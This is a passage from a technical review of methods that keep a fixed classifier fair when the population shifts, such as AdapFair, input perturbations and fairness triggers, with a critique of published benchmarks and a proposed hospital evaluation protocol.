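| Separate classifier with no fairness constraint | 81.9% (0.643) | 80.0% (0.167) | 75.9% (0.243) |
| Post-processing | 67.6% (0.099) | 78.9% (0.011) | 70.9% (0.090) |
| Matched records | 58.3% (0.054) | 83.9% (0.056) | 72.8% (0.096) |
| AdapFair | 68.6% (0.090) | 86.7% (0.095) | 76.6% (0.076) |

The classifier was 3 to 10 points more accurate with AdapFair than with matched records on all three datasets. This is reasonable evidence for training through the classifier, since the preprocessor can then learn which changes would ruin the classifier's predictions. However, the matched records had smaller fairness gaps on the first two datasets, so the methods weren't compared at equal fairness there.

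The correction's effect on accuracy is less clear, because the table doesn't include the accuracy of the neural network before AdapFair corrects it. AdapFair has higher accuracy than the classifier in the first row on two datasets, but that classifier is a support vector machine.

AdapFair also did better than post-processing, by nearly 6 points on the patient data with a slightly smaller gap. No transformation could have done this if the original scores had ranked people as well as possible. Either the preprocessor learned something from the labels that the classifier had not, or the post-processing was badly fitted. In the first case, the result supports treating AdapFair as a newly trained model.

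These experiments fitted and tested the preprocessor on data from the same population. Huang and colleagues also ran tests with simulated drift and with a shift from male to female patients. Those tests are more relevant to the rural hospital's problem.

### Why a small loss is not a bound

A penalty sets no limit on the gap. Suppose one transformation gives a classification loss of 0.40 and a fairness loss of 0.02, and another gives 0.45 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the first has the lower total, 0.21 against 0.225, so training does not close the gap. The second would have the lower total only if λ were below about 0.29.

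A large gap in decisions can remain even when the fairness loss is small. If every woman scores 0.45 and every man 0.55, the squared difference is 0.01, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts all the men and none of the women. The loss guarantees parity only when it is zero. Otherwise, the gap depends on how many people score close to the threshold.

The gap can also vary between runs. In the equal-opportunity test on law students, AdapFair's average gap was 0.092, within the limit of 0.1, but the reported spread was 0.107. A user who trained the preprocessor once could have gotten a gap well over the limit.

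For comparison, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, prove an actual upper bound. Their method trains a classifier that uses only part of its internal representation of a person, called the Fair Space. The bound applies to the classifier's raw outputs before it chooses a class. It states that the distance between any two groups' average outputs is at most

c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC,

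where K is the number of classes, d the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, and B the largest weight in the final layer. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute, and is zero if they are independent. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the share of the smallest group.

With two classes, ten dimensions, a largest weight of 1, a smallest group of 20% and an HSIC of 0.0001, the groups' average outputs can differ by at most about 0.32. This bound doesn't limit the gap in decisions, because two groups can have the same average output but different shares above a threshold. The formula also uses the HSIC of the whole population, which a user can only estimate and which can change when the population does. Unlike AdapFair's penalty, the proof identifies the quantities that someone would have to measure again in a new domain.

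### Hiding gender in photographs

Work on images had already shown that changing the inputs can make a fixed model fairer. In *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022) adapted a technique for fooling image classifiers, in which an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph so that the model misclassifies it. Their pattern is meant to stop the model from recognising the person's gender while leaving it able to recognise, say, a smile.

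The method trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. For each photograph, the generator produces a pattern that changes any pixel value by at most 0.05. The fixed model converts the altered photograph into internal features, and the discriminator learns to predict from them whether the person is a man or a woman. The method trains the generator to make the discriminator fail while the fixed model still predicts the right label.

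If the generator were trained only to maximise the discriminator's errors, it could make women look like men to the model and men look like women. Training therefore also rewards the generator for making the discriminator as uncertain as possible. After training, the generator needs only the photograph, so the user doesn't have to know anyone's gender. But training requires access to the model's internal features as well as its gradients, which is more than AdapFair requires.

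The main tests used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The equalized-odds gap below is the difference between women's and men's false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates.

| Label predicted | Accuracy, before and after | Parity gap, before and after | Equalized-odds gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.6%, 92.5% | 0.175, 0.143 | 0.077, 0.033 |
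| Attractive | 82.4%, 79.7% | 0.502, 0.270 | 0.568, 0.062 |
| Blond hair | 95.6%, 94.5% | 0.179, 0.135 | 0.530, 0.101 |

For "attractive", a model trained from the start to be fair had an accuracy of 79.6% and an equalized-odds gap of 0.072, so altering the photographs worked about as well as training a fair model. When the researchers deliberately made a model more biased by corrupting its training labels, altering the photographs reduced the gap from 0.775 to 0.118.

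The parity gaps show that the method didn't fully hide gender. The model's decision depends only on its internal features, so if those contained no information about gender, the decisions would be independent of gender and the parity gap would be zero, but for "attractive" it was still 0.27. The penalty for wrong labels probably explains part of this, since the annotators rated more women than men as attractive and the generator had to preserve that difference to stay accurate.

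A user without access to the model can train the generator on a substitute. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a generator on their own classifiers, then sent about 20,000 photographs it had altered to commercial face-analysis services from Alibaba and Baidu. For smile detection, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.095 to 0.037 at Alibaba and from 0.104 to 0.039 at Baidu. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points at Alibaba and 2.9 at Baidu. The patterns evidently rely on something that different face classifiers have in common.

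This changed the model but not the population, because the photographs came from the same collection that the researchers had used for training. It is still unknown whether the patterns would work on people photographed elsewhere, with different cameras and lighting. A hospital working with tables of patient data would also find it harder to build a substitute, because it would need to know roughly how the vendor's model represents a patient.

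### Adding the same cue to every input

*Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a much simpler change, adding the same "trigger" to every input. For text, the trigger is usually five words at the end, and for photographs it is a coloured border or a square patch. Training adjusts the trigger to keep predictions accurate while making it hard for a discriminator to predict the person's group from the classifier's output. For equalized odds, the discriminator also receives the true label.

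Adding the same trigger to every input can affect groups differently because the trigger contains a false cue about group membership, strong enough to outweigh the real ones. Suppose a classifier that detects toxic online comments is more likely to flag comments about Muslims than comments about Christians. One comment's own words favour "about Muslims" by 9 to 1, and another's favour "about Christians" by 9 to 1. The trigger is a phrase that is 1,000 times as common in comments about Christians. If the classifier combines these cues by Bayes' rule, the odds for "about Christians" become 1,000 to 9 for the first comment and 9,000 to 1 for the second. Both comments now have a probability above 99% of being about Christians, so the classifier has almost no basis for treating them differently.

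Zhang and colleagues prove that equalized odds holds in the limit as the false cue becomes certain. The proof assumes that every feature of an input relates to either the label or the group, but not both. That assumption is doubtful for real comments, because a religious slur is evidence of both toxicity and the group concerned. The trigger must also be absent from the classifier's training data. If the vendor later updated the model on comments containing the trigger, the model could learn to ignore it.

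The learned triggers look like false cues. One was "paul long course parish body", and a separate classifier gave a 98% probability that this phrase alone was about Christians. Adding it to a harmless comment about Muslims cut the predicted toxicity from 0.149 to 0.073.

On a collection of 448,000 online comments, a trigger reduced equalized-odds bias from 0.054 to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.7%. Only 11.3% of the comments were toxic, so a model that called every comment harmless would be right almost 89% of the time. Another method, which retrained the whole model, reached zero bias with 88.8% accuracy. It had probably learned to call every comment harmless, which in practice is the solution of giving everyone the same score.

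A trigger has few parameters, so it needs little data. Trained on about 450 comments, it reduced the equalized-odds bias from 0.054 to 0.033, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on the same comments didn't reduce the bias. A trigger would suit a hospital with a small adaptation sample.

The triggers of Zhang and colleagues reduced bias less than the individual patterns of Wang, Dong and colleagues. For predicting blond hair on CelebA, a border trigger cut the equalized-odds bias by 28% and accuracy by 1 point, while the individual patterns cut the bias by 81% with about the same loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on about 81,000 photographs and Zhang and colleagues on only 1,627. A patch trigger with a heavier fairness penalty cut the bias by 48%, but accuracy fell by 7 points.

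For tables of data, Zhang and colleagues add the same numbers, called a trigger, to everyone's record. This can't help if the classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, because everyone's total changes by the same amount. In the one-feature example, it would move the threshold for women and men together. A trigger can close a gap in a more complicated model. On the Adult census data, it reduced a small neural network's bias about as much as fine-tuning the network for fairness did. A hospital that doesn't know the form of the vendor's model can't tell in advance whether this approach could work.

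They also trained a trigger using only the classifier's predictions, with 30 queries for each gradient estimate. This improved fairness but greatly reduced accuracy. Triggers trained on one model carried over to copies trained from a different random start, and from a hair-colour classifier to a smile classifier with a different architecture, though accuracy fell more in the second case.

None of these tests involved a new population. If people in one group start using a new expression that the model misclassifies as an insult, the trigger won't protect them, because the error no longer comes from the model's inference about the group.

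### Recent methods for large frozen models

Developers now often build on a large pretrained model without changing its parameters, which makes corrections outside the model more attractive. Several methods from 2026 make such corrections, but they apply them after the frozen part rather than to the input.

*FairNVT* (2026) describes a method that trains two small networks on the internal representation from a frozen image or language model. One extracts information for the task and the other extracts information about the sensitive attribute. The method then adds random noise to the second network's output so that the final prediction depends less on it. The rural hospital couldn't use this method with the vendor's model, which returns only scores, but could use it with an open model whose representations the hospital can read.

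*A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) describes a method that requires only predictions. It trains a small second model and a gate that sets how much weight each model gets for each person. If the fixed model scores a patient at 0.2, the small model scores her at 0.6, and the gate gives the fixed model 70% of the weight, the combined score is 0.32. A setting similar to λ controls how closely the combined predictions follow the original ones. The method explicitly adds a new trained model. Its gate gives users a measure of how much the fixed model still contributes, which a preprocessor does not provide.

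The developers of a large model can also build fairness into it before it is frozen. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for a model that makes predictions on many tables of data. On census data from Alabama, the saved versions of one model offered a range of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy and were competitive with ordinary models trained under fairness constraints for that task. A buyer could choose among such versions without training anything, but only if the vendor had prepared them.

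## Judging a test of adapted preprocessing

Wang, Ustun and Calmon did not test their transport repair on a changed population, but Huang and colleagues tested AdapFair on changed data in 2024 and again in a 2025 version of the paper. The results look good, but their value depends on what the rival methods were given and how well a trivial rule would have done.

### An artificial shift

The 2024 version includes a test on artificial data. Each record has two numbers and belongs to one of two groups. Group 0 has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and group 1 has 300 positives and 1,000 negatives. Huang and colleagues drew each of these four sets from its own bell-shaped cluster and trained a classifier on them. They then made a shifted dataset by moving every cluster's centre by 10 on both axes and raising the correlation between the two numbers from 0.2 to 0.7. The base rates stayed at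 50% and 23%.

Within a cluster, each number has a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the clusters moved by 18 standard deviations. No shifted record resembles an original one. Populations rarely drift that far, but a laboratory that changes its units can suddenly produce a shift this large.

In the original data, positives have lower values of the second number than negatives, and in group 0 they also have lower values of the first. A classifier that has learned this pattern classifies everyone in the shifted data as negative.

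| Method | Original data: accuracy (parity gap) | Shifted data: accuracy (parity gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, no fairness constraint | 92.0% (0.279) | 91.9% (0.203) |
| Post-processing | 87.4% (0.096) | 61.3% (0.000) |
| Matched records, new classifier | 90.4% (0.106) | 76.3% (0.110) |
| Matched records, fixed classifier | 89.9% (0.088) | 73.7% (0.124) |
| AdapFair | 88.7% (0.084) | 89.1% (0.076) |

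For the shifted column, the support vector machine and the "new classifier" method trained on the shifted data and did not use the fixed classifier. AdapFair kept the fixed classifier and fitted its transformations to the shifted data. It did as well on that data as on the original data, where matching the records had been slightly more accurate.

### The method with no gap

Post-processing has the smallest gap in the table, but it is useless, apparently because it rejects everyone. Of the 3,300 records, 2,000 are negative, so a rule that rejects everyone is right 60.6% of the time and has a gap of exactly zero. The reported accuracy is slightly higher, at 61.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But neither the accuracy nor the gap varies across runs, and a method that accepted even a few people would be unlikely to get a gap of zero every time.

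The method probably failed because it treated the scores as accurate probabilities. If every score is close to zero, it will estimate that rejecting everyone causes almost no errors. Rejecting everyone is also perfectly fair by its measure, so it would settle on that solution. Thresholds fitted to labelled records from the shifted data might have done much better if the scores still had some of their original order.

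Switching to equalized odds or equal opportunity wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a classifier that rejects everyone has true and false positive rates of zero in both groups and so satisfies both measures. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, warn that a constant output has no equalized-odds gap and that such fairness is meaningless. They also report the variance in accuracy across the four combinations of group and label. A classifier that rejects everyone is right about every negative and wrong about every positive, so this variance is as large as it can be.

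*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) uses the same four combinations but reports the average of the four accuracies and the lowest of them. Rejecting everyone gives an average of 50% and a lowest accuracy of 0%.

Any report of a fairness gap should also give the accuracy, the share accepted in each group, and the accuracy of the best constant rule, which gives everyone the same answer. Ding and colleagues publish that last figure for their census tasks. When predicting whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, logistic regression is right 73.7% of the time, barely more than the constant rule's 73.6%.

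Some published results are worse than giving everyone the same prediction. In AdapFair's appendix, one test on patient data aims for equalized odds with no shift in the data. Matching records before they reached the fixed classifier gave 65.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.176. Flagging every patient would have given 67.8% accuracy and no gap.

Methods that fall between a constant classifier and a good one are harder to judge, because demographic parity can be met partly by chance. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that a model may give positive decisions at random to the group that gets too few. Random rejections work too. If a user takes the support vector machine trained on the shifted data and rejects a random 39% of people regardless of its predictions, the gap falls from 0.203 to 0.124 and the accuracy to about 80%. On average, matched records with the fixed classifier did worse than this,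 with the same gap but an accuracy of only 73.7%.

The same calculation favours AdapFair. Random rejection would reach AdapFair's gap of 0.076 only at an accuracy of 72%, while AdapFair's accuracy was 89.1%. Even a perfect predictor couldn't exceed 92.4% at that gap, because the groups' base rates are 27 points apart.

The averages for matched records also hide large differences between runs. The reported spread in accuracy is 20.5 percentage points with the fixed classifier and 15.6 with a new one, so some runs probably worked and others failed completely. A user who fits a preprocessor only once needs to know how often runs fail.

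### What two subtractions would have done

Huang and colleagues publish the formulas for their clusters, so one can estimate how a much simpler correction would have performed. A linear rule can stand in for the fixed classifier, accepting a record when the second number plus 0.2 times the first is below −0.1. On the original data, this rule is right 92% of the time, as is the support vector machine.

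If we subtract 10 from both numbers in every shifted record before applying the rule, the changed correlation does little harm. The rule is then right about 91% of the time, with a parity gap of 0.24. Separate thresholds for the two groups can reduce the gap to 0.076, with an accuracy of about 88%. That accuracy is 1.5 points below AdapFair's, which had a spread of 3.1 points between runs.

A user could estimate the 10 without labels or advance knowledge of it by comparing the average of each input before and after the shift, and software that standardises the new data would remove it automatically. This works here because the mix of groups and labels stayed the same. If the base rates had also changed, part of the difference in averages would come from that change, and removing it would introduce errors.

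The synthetic test shows that AdapFair found a good correction by itself, from a starting point where the classifier was useless. But no row in the table shows whether the shift required a trained transformation.

### From men's records to women's

The test closest to the rural hospital's problem uses health records. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on men only, then fitted a preprocessor so that the classifier could be used on women. The sensitive attribute was age.

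The 2024 version compares this with a preprocessor fitted in front of a classifier trained on women. The two were nearly equal. With matched records, the men's classifier varied widely in accuracy and fairness.

The result could mean that preprocessing transfers a model from men to women with almost no loss, or that men's and women's data differ little to begin with. Among men, 71.0% of records have a positive label, and among women 71.4%. The base rates are also similar within each age group, at 49.7% for men and 51.4% for women in one, and 81.4% and 83.0% in the other. If only the base rates had changed, the men's classifier would have kept its error rates on women, and its parity gap would have moved by less than 2 points. Women's inputs may still differ from men's in ways that matter, but this comparison can't show that. Testing it would require running the men's classifier on women with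 no preprocessor, or with new thresholds only.

Another possible explanation is that the preprocessor did most of the predicting. Huang and colleagues had labelled records from 62,634 women to fit the preprocessor, compared with records from 50,815 men to train the original classifier. With that much data, a flexible transformation can learn which women are likely to be positive, and it may then matter little whether the classifier was trained on men or women.

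A user with more labelled patients than the vendor had would normally train a new model. The case for a preprocessor is strongest when the new population has only a few hundred labels, and this test doesn't cover that situation.

### From Michigan to Alabama

The 2025 version adds a test on income data, with a classifier trained in Michigan and used in Alabama. It shows the results of this test and the health test as scatter plots over five runs, without a table, so readers have to estimate each value from the position of a dot.

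Five runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. If accuracy varies between runs as much as AdapFair's did in the shifted synthetic test, a 95% interval for the average extends almost 4 percentage points on either side. Two methods whose plotted results overlap may differ by several percentage points or not at all.

The 2025 version reports a collapse in performance for models carried over from Michigan. The difference in base rates can't explain this collapse. According to the appendix, 33.9% of people in the Michigan data have a positive label, compared with 30.7% in Alabama. If the true and false positive rates had stayed the same, that 3.2-point difference could have changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Something else must have changed, but the paper doesn't identify it.

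A collapse looks unusual compared with other measurements of transfer between states. Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network on income data from one state and used it in another. The table gives the network's average accuracy over the four combinations of label and group, and its accuracy in the worst combination.

| State where the model is used | Trained there: average (worst) | Trained elsewhere: average (worst) | Where it was trained |
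|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 77.2% (59.4%) | 75.6% (56.3%) | Michigan |
| Massachusetts | 80.8% (73.8%) | 76.8% (60.2%) | Arizona |
| Michigan | 75.7% (58.0%) | 79.1% (71.3%) | Massachusetts |

The Michigan model lost less than 2 points on average in Arizona. The largest average loss was 4 points, and the Massachusetts model did better in Michigan than Michigan's own model. The result for the worst combination changed much more, falling by 13 to 14 points in one of the three cases and rising by 13 to 14 in another. So moving a model to another state can seriously hurt one group while the average looks fine, which would be a good reason to adapt the model, although none of these figures resembles a general breakdown.

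Alabama may be a special case, since Ding and colleagues found transfer between states unpredictable. The cause may also be technical. Census records usually include place of birth, and most people in Alabama were born there, while few people in Michigan were. If the test used that variable, most of the Alabama records would have contained a value that was very rare in the Michigan model's training data. Repeating the test without the variable would show whether it was responsible. If it was, the remedy would be to leave it out, which is easier than training a preprocessor.

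### Who saw data from the new population

Barrainkua and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to the target domain. A user may have labelled records with the sensitive attribute, labelled records without it, or nothing. A method with more access should do better, so a comparison of methods also reflects how much access each one had.

In the 2025 tests, Huang and colleagues compared the methods on unequal terms. They trained AdapFair on the true labels of thousands of people in the target domain, Alabama. Its main rivals learn a fair representation, meaning an altered version of everyone's inputs that hides group membership. Huang and colleagues trained these rivals only on the source data, which included no one from Alabama, and applied them unchanged to the target.

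Access to target data can improve accuracy substantially, even without labels. An and colleagues trained models to recognise gender in one collection of face photographs and tested them on another, with race as the sensitive attribute. A model trained only on the first collection was right about 74% of the time on the second. Models that also trained on unlabelled photographs from the second collection, using their own predictions as labels, reached 83% to 86%. An older method that used the same photographs stayed below 75%, so the benefit depends on how a method uses the data. If AdapFair beats a source-only method by ten points, the advantage may come entirely from its access to target data.

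The unequal comparison can help a buyer decide whether to rely on a fair representation from the vendor or collect local labels, but it can't show that AdapFair is the best use of those labels.

The 2024 synthetic test was a fairer comparison in this respect, because matched records also had access to the shifted data. Its support vector machine trained on the shifted data was nearly 3 points more accurate than AdapFair but had a much larger gap between groups. Huang and colleagues left out the obvious comparison, which was the same machine with a separate threshold for each group.

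### How much of the model is new

The argument for a preprocessor is that it spares the user from retraining a large model. This is plausible for skin images, where the classifier has 20 million parameters, but not for tabular data, where the classifier is small. Going by the layer sizes in the 2025 version's appendix, the preprocessor for tabular data is far larger than the classifier.

For example, suppose each record has ten inputs and the classifier has one hidden layer of 20 units. The classifier then has 241 parameters, 220 in the hidden layer and 21 in the output. A normalizing flow works in steps, and in each step a small network uses half of the inputs to calculate how much to change the other half. If that network has two hidden layers of 50 units each, it has 3,360 parameters. Six steps for each of two groups need 40,320 parameters, more than 160 times as many as the classifier.

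In a case like this, training the preprocessor takes more computing than replacing the classifier. It also lets the optimiser fit chance patterns in a small adaptation sample far more easily. A hospital might still have to train a preprocessor if the vendor's contract forbids replacing the classifier, but it should not expect to save work.

Kim and colleagues' method, by contrast, adjusts only 8,320 parameters of TabPFN, or 0.016% of the model, and leaves the rest unchanged. TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, which its developers trained in advance on many artificial tables. It predicts new cases from labelled examples that the user supplies.

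Models of this kind also weaken the claim that retraining takes a lot of time and computing. Without any adjustment, TabPFN took an average of 5.4 seconds to produce a set of results on five standard datasets. A hospital with labelled patient data could have a local model within a minute to compare with the vendor's.

### Separate samples from the target

Suppose the rural hospital has 3,000 patients with known outcomes and wants to know whether a preprocessor would help. It should first set aside 1,000 patients for the final test and 500 for choosing settings such as λ, the weight AdapFair gives to accuracy. The other 1,500 form the adaptation sample. All of a patient's records should go in the same sample. If possible, the test patients should be the most recent ones, because the hospital will use the preprocessor on future patients.

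It is easy to overlook which sample was used to choose a method's settings. Huang and colleagues report each method's best accuracy among the settings that kept the gap below 0.1, but they don't specify in the table's note which sample they used to choose those settings. Choosing them on the test sample would overstate every method's accuracy, especially that of the method with the most settings. Suppose a hospital tries ten settings that are all truly 78% accurate and tests each on a different 1,000 patients. The best of the ten will appear to be about 80% accurate. The effect is smaller if all ten are tested on the same 1,000 patients, but it doesn't disappear.

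The choice of setting also affects the reported gap. Some settings with a true gap slightly above 0.1 will have a measured gap below 0.1 on any given sample by luck, and those are the ones that get reported.

Testing on only one kind of target is another weakness, because a method can work in Alabama and fail in Arizona. The three moves in Kim and colleagues' table had average effects of −1.6, −4.0 and +3.4 points. Census data make it easy to test many moves, as An and colleagues did when they trained in California and tested in all the other states. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) provides ready-made transfer datasets, ACS-Transfer and Heritage-Health-Transfer, from the same census and health sources that AdapFair's tests use. Anyone who uses such a dataset should check what changes in it, since "transfer" in this literature often means a new prediction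 task rather than a new population.

### Rivals with the same labels

Every rival should get the same 1,500 patients, with their labels and their groups. Each one tests a different explanation for the preprocessor's success.

| Rival | What it would mean if it did as well as the preprocessor |
|---|---|
| The fixed classifier with no change | The shift did no harm that needed correcting |
| A new threshold for each group | The scores still rank people properly, so there is no need to alter records |
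| A simple rescaling of each input, followed by new thresholds | The shift was mostly a change of units or calibration |
| A new classifier trained on the adaptation sample | The vendor's model adds nothing to what the hospital can learn from its own patients |
| The same preprocessor in front of a network with random parameters | The preprocessor makes the predictions, and the fixed classifier only passes them on |
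| The vendor's model, updated with unlabelled target data | Labels were unnecessary, and the ban on changing the model is what makes the problem hard |

Threshold adjustment deserves a serious effort as a baseline. Ding and colleagues conjecture that on their census tasks no method for demographic parity or equal error rates will beat threshold adjustment applied to the best unconstrained classifier. They reason that a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees is probably close to the best possible predictor on these data, in which case threshold adjustment is optimal in theory. A preprocessor that beats threshold adjustment in Alabama would therefore suggest that the Michigan classifier ranks Alabamians badly. The natural next comparison would be with a tree ensemble trained in Alabama, with its own thresholds.

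It is easy to choose a weak baseline for a new preprocessor. On national data, an older preprocessing method that learns a fair representation lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 78.7% but narrowed the parity gap only from 17.7 to 16.6 points. Thresholds lowered accuracy slightly less and nearly eliminated the gap, so merely beating the older method is not much of an achievement for a new preprocessor.

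Local training is also a strong alternative. Ding and colleagues trained a separate classifier with separate thresholds for each state and got 80.2% accuracy across the country, compared with 79.2% for a single national model with thresholds. The parity gap stayed below one point in both cases.

The random network tests the earlier concern that a flexible preprocessor may make all the predictions itself. The network has not been trained on patient data, but its score still depends on its inputs. If the preprocessor works as well with this network as with the vendor's model, the vendor's training has contributed nothing. If it works much worse with the random network, the vendor's training is contributing useful information, which is strong evidence for keeping the vendor's model.

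### Rivals that update the model

Some methods change the model's parameters but need no labels from the new population. The rural hospital couldn't use them without the vendor's help. They belong in a test anyway, because comparing against them shows how much the hospital loses by keeping the classifier fixed.

An and colleagues' method starts from labelled source data and target records that show each person's group but not the label. The model learns to be accurate and fair on the source data while also training on its own predictions for the target data. It predicts a label for each target record, keeps only the confident predictions, and learns to give the same answer after a change that shouldn't matter, such as cropping a photograph. Groups with few confident predictions get more weight, because otherwise the model would improve fastest on the people it already handles well. The improved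 model then produces the next set of labels.

On the face photographs, they measured the equalized-odds gap as the average of the differences in true positive and true negative rates.

| Method | Accuracy, first collection | Gap, first collection | Accuracy, second collection | Gap, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 4.8 points | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| Fair training on the first collection | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
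| Fair training plus ordinary self-training | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| An and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

Fair training halved the gap in the first collection, but none of the benefit carried over to the new data. Ordinary self-training improved accuracy by almost 10 points but barely changed the gap, whereas weighting the groups reduced it.

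The method depends on knowing which changes shouldn't matter. When An and colleagues allowed only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the second collection fell from 85.5% to 77.3%. Fewer harmless changes are possible for patient records than for photographs. For example, adding a little random noise to a blood-test result could turn a healthy value into a worrying one. An and colleagues did use random noise for census data. The model trained in California became fairer in most other states than a model that had only fair training, but its accuracy improved only slightly.

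*Preserving Fairness in AI Under Domain Shift* (Stan and Rostami, 2024) presents a method for updating a fair model so that its internal representation of people stays unbiased when the inputs shift. Their method also uses only unlabelled new data, and they tested it on three common fairness datasets.

If AdapFair with 1,500 labels only matches one of these methods with none, a hospital with a cooperative vendor should ask for an update instead. If AdapFair does clearly better, the hospital should let the vendor fine-tune the model on the same 1,500 patients, to check whether the advantage comes from the labels. A fair test should also include a case where the same records now lead to different outcomes, as in the example of the new heart drug. Methods without labels can't detect this change, so they would go on training the model to give its old answers.

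Some methods need nothing from the target. Kim and colleagues train for the worst mixture of subgroups they can construct from the source data. This raised accuracy in the worst combination of group and label from 64% to 72%, averaged over their three moves between states. The gain was 12 points for the move from Arizona to Massachusetts, but for the move from Massachusetts to Michigan the result was slightly worse than without the method.

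### Several sample sizes

The hospital should fit every method to 100, 300, 750 and 1,500 patients, with several random draws at each size, and plot accuracy and the gap against the number of labels. The ranking of the methods will probably change as the number of labels grows. With 100 patients, two thresholds are about all anyone can fit reliably. With 60,000, as in the health test, a new classifier should do at least as well as anything built around the old one. A preprocessor is worth having only if it beats both the thresholds and the new classifier over some range in between.

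Such a curve also shows how much more labels would help. If the preprocessor starts to outperform thresholds only at 1,200 patients and the hospital gains 40 readmission outcomes a week, the hospital will need 30 weeks to reach that number and can use thresholds until then.

Small samples also make failed runs more common, so the hospital should report how often a method did worse than the fixed classifier, as well as its average result. A method that gains 2 points in nine draws and loses 15 in the tenth gains 0.3 points on average, but a hospital has only one sample to fit the method to, so it could get the 15-point loss.

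### Measures that nobody optimised

A preprocessor trained for demographic parity will usually reduce the parity gap, so its effect on other measures is more informative. In the shifted synthetic data, the base rates of 50% and 23% make a conflict between parity and equalized odds unavoidable. To get a parity gap of 0.076 with as few errors as possible, even a perfect predictor would have to accept 251 of the 1,000 negatives in group 1 and none in group 0, creating a 25-point gap in false positive rates. AdapFair's parity result therefore almost certainly came with a large equalized-odds gap, which the table doesn't include.

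The hospital should report each group's true and false positive rates, precision, calibration and share of patients flagged, both before and after the correction. It should do the same for groups not used in the fitting, such as age bands when the preprocessor was fitted using sex. If women's true positive rate rises because the model now flags many more young women, older women may be no better off.

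Since AdapFair aims for equal score distributions, the hospital can also test whether it achieves them by moving the threshold. The gap will be small at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 if the preprocessor has matched the scores, but not if it has only moved people across the line at 0.3.

### A second shift

AdapFair is meant to provide "continuous fairness", so a test of it has to continue after the adaptation, when the preprocessor and the classifier together are again a fixed classifier.

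The 2024 appendix comes closest to this. In the comparison of flows with an ordinary network described earlier, the small change in the data moved the cluster centres by 0.3, about half a standard deviation. For each value of λ, Huang and colleagues averaged the changes in accuracy and fairness, and their boxplots show the averages for all values together. That is a reasonable way to compare two designs, but a user will have chosen a single λ and can't tell from a boxplot how much accuracy and fairness change at that value.

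A hospital can create a second shift whose effects it can predict. It resamples its test patients so that readmissions among women double, without changing the mix of records among readmitted women or among the other women. As shown earlier, the equalized-odds gap should then change only by chance, so a large change means the evaluation contains a mistake. The parity gap should change by an amount the hospital can calculate beforehand. The hospital can then reweight the same patients towards older women. No such rule predicts the gaps under that shift, so the hospital learns something new from the result.

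The hardest test tracks the preprocessor over real time. The hospital fits it on one year's patients and, without refitting it, compares its fairness in each quarter of the next year with that of the uncorrected classifier and the threshold version. If the preprocessor loses its advantage after two quarters, the hospital has to refit it twice a year.

Every refit needs new labels, so the test should also include the delay before they arrive. A hospital knows after a month whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days, but a lender with three-year loans would be fitting its 2026 preprocessor to people who borrowed in 2023.
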